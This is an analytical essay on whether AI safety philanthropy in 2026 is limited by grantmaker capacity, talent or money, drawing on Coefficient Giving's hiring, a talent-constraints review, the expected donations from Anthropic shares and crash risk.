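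A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it would be better to count the people who could work in the field if somebody funded them. Abramovitch answered that some people would include nearly everyone in that group. His ratio leaves out the work of turning people down, which can take most of a grantmaker's time. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai, for example, had 581 applications to consider to fund 33 projects.

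Abramovitch was responding to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which Muehlhauser published in May 2026. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that each unfilled post usually delayed that money by another year.

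Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating new organisations. According to Hazell, the call was for work on AI governance. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, had warned in the call that it might have to pause if staff couldn't keep up. To create an organisation, staff look for an important gap, design a project to fill it and recruit a founder, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

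The best evidence for Muehlhauser's argument comes from Coefficient Giving, whose technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If grantmaker capacity had not been a limit, tripling the staff would have added few good grants. Hiring may not explain all of the growth, though, because Berger thought better AI models had also made safety research more productive.

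Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had earlier agreed that a lack of grantmakers was holding the programme back. But when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. So the programme may have been short of good projects as well as grantmakers, as in the third row of the example.

The spending forecast has held up well. By August, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In an early September interview, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger said that the organisation had already spent more than twice its total for the previous year. With more grantmakers it might have spent $1.5 billion, but its spending was still growing very fast while it was "extremely bottlenecked".

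### A shortage with 1,500 applicants

Much of the public evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from people trying to recruit them. Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement. Hazell was about to join the Astralis Foundation, which he listed among the places where aspiring grantmakers might apply. 80,000 Hours' guide to the career drew on interviews with staff at Coefficient Giving, where its author used to work. Enthusiasm from people in the field isn't suspicious in itself, since people are more likely to take a job they think is important.

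Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it didn't have enough applications. A reader later posted the rejection email for the same roles, which mentioned more than 1,500 applicants, and suggested that the bottleneck was imaginary. But a funder can have many applicants and few it would trust with $30 million, just as it can receive hundreds of proposals and like only a few. Muehlhauser said that rounds often ended with too few candidates above the organisation's bar.

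Several readers asked why it didn't lower that bar, or hire more managers to supervise less experienced people. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time was scarce too. That answer is weak if the alternative really is leaving $30 million idle for a year, unless a poor grantmaker could do serious harm. Another reader suggested investigating grants less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that funders in the field already seemed to be doing so.

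Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that SFF almost entirely responds to applications, whereas his new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and recruiting founders. He also had information about some SFF grantees that made him doubt them.

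That reply narrows the claim considerably. The scarcest grantmakers seem to be those who can help start new organisations, while judging existing organisations may be easier with temporary staff. The value of hiring more grantmakers therefore depends on how well the new organisations turn out.

Another commenter, Aaron Scher, reached a similar conclusion by imagining fields that varied in how many strong applicants and how much money they had. He thought AI safety had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so grantmakers might do more good by leaving grantmaking to do safety work, unless they were successful at creating new projects. Muehlhauser reports "strong success with this so far" but gives no figures. Coefficient Giving could settle much of the argument by publishing how many founders it has recruited, how much staff time each took, and how many of their organisations are doing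 well after two years.

Delay can do harm even when a project would eventually find money. 80,000 Hours describes a pair of researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other offers. Coefficient Giving gave them money to start an organisation, and thinks they probably wouldn't have done so if it had moved more slowly. Such a loss would be very hard to notice afterwards, because the researchers would have taken other jobs.

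### The evidence on people

The fullest account of hiring in the field is the spring 2026 review of talent constraints, which describes many of its sources as outdated or unreliable. The reviewer, who had been in AI safety for four months, gathered every relevant post and document they could find from about the previous three years, interviewed five senior operations staff, and spoke to several others.

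| Type of role | What the review found | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | Many junior researchers, too few senior ones to supervise them | Interviews with hiring managers, fellowship numbers |
| Policy and governance | A need for people with both technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators | One post from 2023 and unpublished data |
| Operations and fieldbuilding | Many applicants but few who suit the job, especially at senior level | Recent posts, interviews and anecdotes |
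| Grantmaking | Too few people, many of them junior | Posts and comments by grantmakers |
| Leadership and founding | Probably too few leaders, unclear whether founders are scarce | Anecdotes |

The finding on technical research is the best supported. The reviewer expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many of these fellows will need supervision, and employers short of senior researchers prefer to hire people who can work alone. Extra money for fellowships might therefore add junior researchers whom nobody has time to manage.

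Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Money probably doesn't limit those programmes, but good applicants may not be scarce either. Staff have little time to assess each of thousands of applications, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. A programme that rejects 97% of applicants must be turning away some who would have done well, so part of the apparent shortage of talent may arise because staff don't have enough time to recognise good applicants.

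The reviewer searched for solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders but found none, and thinks founders may mostly lack support. This counts somewhat against Muehlhauser's view that founders are another bottleneck, though a funder trying to recruit founders would learn things that don't appear in public posts. The review doesn't independently confirm the shortage of grantmakers, because it cites Hazell's estimate and Hazell commented on a draft. The reviewer acknowledges relying heavily on a few people who publish a lot, particularly staff at Coefficient Giving and MATS.

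A stronger hint comes from the 2026 summit, whose organisers called talent the binding constraint in their summary of attendees' memos. But neither the memos nor the review shows how many funded jobs are vacant or for how long, which would be the most direct evidence.

Whether the shortage appears to be of money or of people also depends on the time allowed. Money can't turn a recent graduate into an experienced research manager in a month, but it can pay for five years of training or for a salary that attracts a manager from industry. Someone who asks what doubled funding would do immediately will therefore find a shortage of people more often than someone who asks what it would do by 2031.

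### The donations expected from AI companies

The doubling may soon happen. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, predicted in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars in charitable capital would soon become available. She valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion, and also counted the Anthropic founders' pledges and the company's generous matching of employees' donations.

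Sources report her projection differently. James Pollard of the Associated Press (2026) gives at least $37 billion a year, 80,000 Hours gives $37 billion to $100 billion, and *philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* gives around $50 billion. Berger's $40 billion is also based on her model, so the four figures are not independent. The $37 billion figure comes from assets of about $370 billion and a guess that donors will spend 10% of them each year. At 5%, it would be $18.5 billion.

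These sums cover all causes. If AI safety received 5% of $37 billion, it would get an extra $1.85 billion a year, doubling the 2026 total in Manifund's list. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a more detailed model, estimates $6.84 billion a year for strictly defined AI safety. Almost all the uncertainty is in how much money donors can use, how fast they spend it and which causes they choose. The main result depends on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic founders, and the money available jumps in 2028.

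AI safety competes with other fields for the same money. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series from the Center for Global Development, suggests spending it on causes such as vaccination and the health of mothers and newborns.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its shares a public price and set the dates when their owners can sell. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels through which the wealth could reach charities. The amounts below use the offer price of $83 a share.

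| Channel | Approximate value | Earliest date | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable | The company has contributed the shares |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66bn | Mostly spring 2027 | Employees have pledged shares through a company programme |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | Part in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Voluntary and revocable |

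Together these are worth about $248 billion, and the total changes by about $30 billion for every $10 change in the share price. The price moved by more than $10 in the first three days of trading.

The listing has therefore made a large increase in giving much more likely, but little of the money has reached AI safety work yet. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement. If donors can't find advisers they trust, the money could stay there for years, and a shortage of grantmakers would look like a delay in giving.

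Anthropic's early gifts are weak evidence of what share AI safety will get. It has pledged $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, but that is political spending, separate from the charitable pledges.

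### What a crash would do

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 and added comments from about five people. One commenter reported that the AI model Claude's estimate was 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything.

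An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the $248 billion to about $50 billion. A 10% chance of such a fall lowers the expected total by only 8%, which hardly matters to someone estimating average giving. The risk matters much more to an organisation that has hired 20 people on the assumption that new donors will renew its grants. Chen's two-year window also covers the period when most of the shares become available, so a crash could come before many donors had given anything.

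The closest precedent is FTX, whose money encouraged people to leave other jobs and start projects shortly before it disappeared. Unlike with FTX, nobody is likely to demand past donations back, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, because the employees will have earned their shares legitimately. If the donations stopped, groups would lose future grants but could keep what they had already received.

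One of Chen's commenters thought money might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because slower AI progress would make the work less urgent. The field would have more time if the companies failed because AI had stopped improving. But Chen gives the counterexample of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's AI, in which case the danger could remain after donors had lost much of their wealth.

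The risk of a crash is a reason to expand grantmaking in ways that are easy to reverse. Lightcone Commons lets many donors share evaluators and leave whenever they like. This arrangement needs fewer permanent staff than a separate team at every foundation.

### The projects that large funders miss

Many people accept that the field as a whole has plenty of money but think small, political and unorthodox projects still lack funding. The grant round at grantmaking.ai supports this view, because reviewers had already endorsed many of the projects it couldn't afford, so grantmaker time was no longer limiting those projects.

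A shortage of grantmakers can leave small projects without money, since busy funders favour large grants, as Savoie argued. Small groups then experience the funders' lack of staff as a lack of money. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that the legal and operating costs of grantmaking rise with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size.

Other groups are short of money because funders don't want to support them. Hazell acknowledges that funders sometimes have firm preferences against work their own grantmakers consider good. One critic of Hazell's post said campaigns for a pause in AI development got far too little money, and blamed the influence of people who own Anthropic shares. New donors from AI companies may make this worse, since many will presumably be reluctant to fund groups that want to halt their employer's work.

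However, political work in general is no longer short of money, since the pro-safety PACs that Hashim and Irwin describe have grown. Anthropic's $40 million alone is larger than SFF's 2025 round. The claim is more plausible for grassroots groups and for organisations that oppose the AI companies outright.

Whether a particular group can use more money matters more to an individual donor than how short of money the field is on average. Someone who knows a capable organiser needing $50,000 can give it without waiting for a foundation, and that money would do good even if a foundation with $1 billion could not spend another dollar well.

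Better records of rejections would show how common such cases are. Funders could record whether they declined each proposal because they had no money, lacked time to assess it, judged it below their bar or could not support that kind of work. They could then publish the number of proposals and the amount requested for each reason. One reader asked Coefficient Giving to share something similar with SFF, so that SFF's evaluators could tell which groups were only waiting in a queue. An outside panel would need to recheck a sample of the rejections, since a tired grantmaker may call a proposal weak after reading it for five minutes.

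A donor could also run a direct, fairly cheap experiment by giving experienced evaluators $5 million for political and unorthodox projects that need less than $250,000 each, and asking them to apply the same bar throughout. If they quickly found $15 million of work above that bar, money was the limit. If they had too little time to read the applications, the limit was grantmaker capacity. If they read everything carefully and still couldn't spend the $5 million, good projects or people were scarce. A year later, the donor could check whether the funded groups had filled their jobs.

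The share sales expected in 2027 could provide a larger test, if funders start keeping these records beforehand. Suppose giving doubles. If small groups still wait as long for an answer and get no more money, the cause is probably a lack of grantmakers or donors' dislike of the work, and the stated reasons for rejection would help show which. If the groups get the money but their jobs stay unfilled, they were short of people. If they hire quickly and reviewers rate their work as highly as before, they were short of money.
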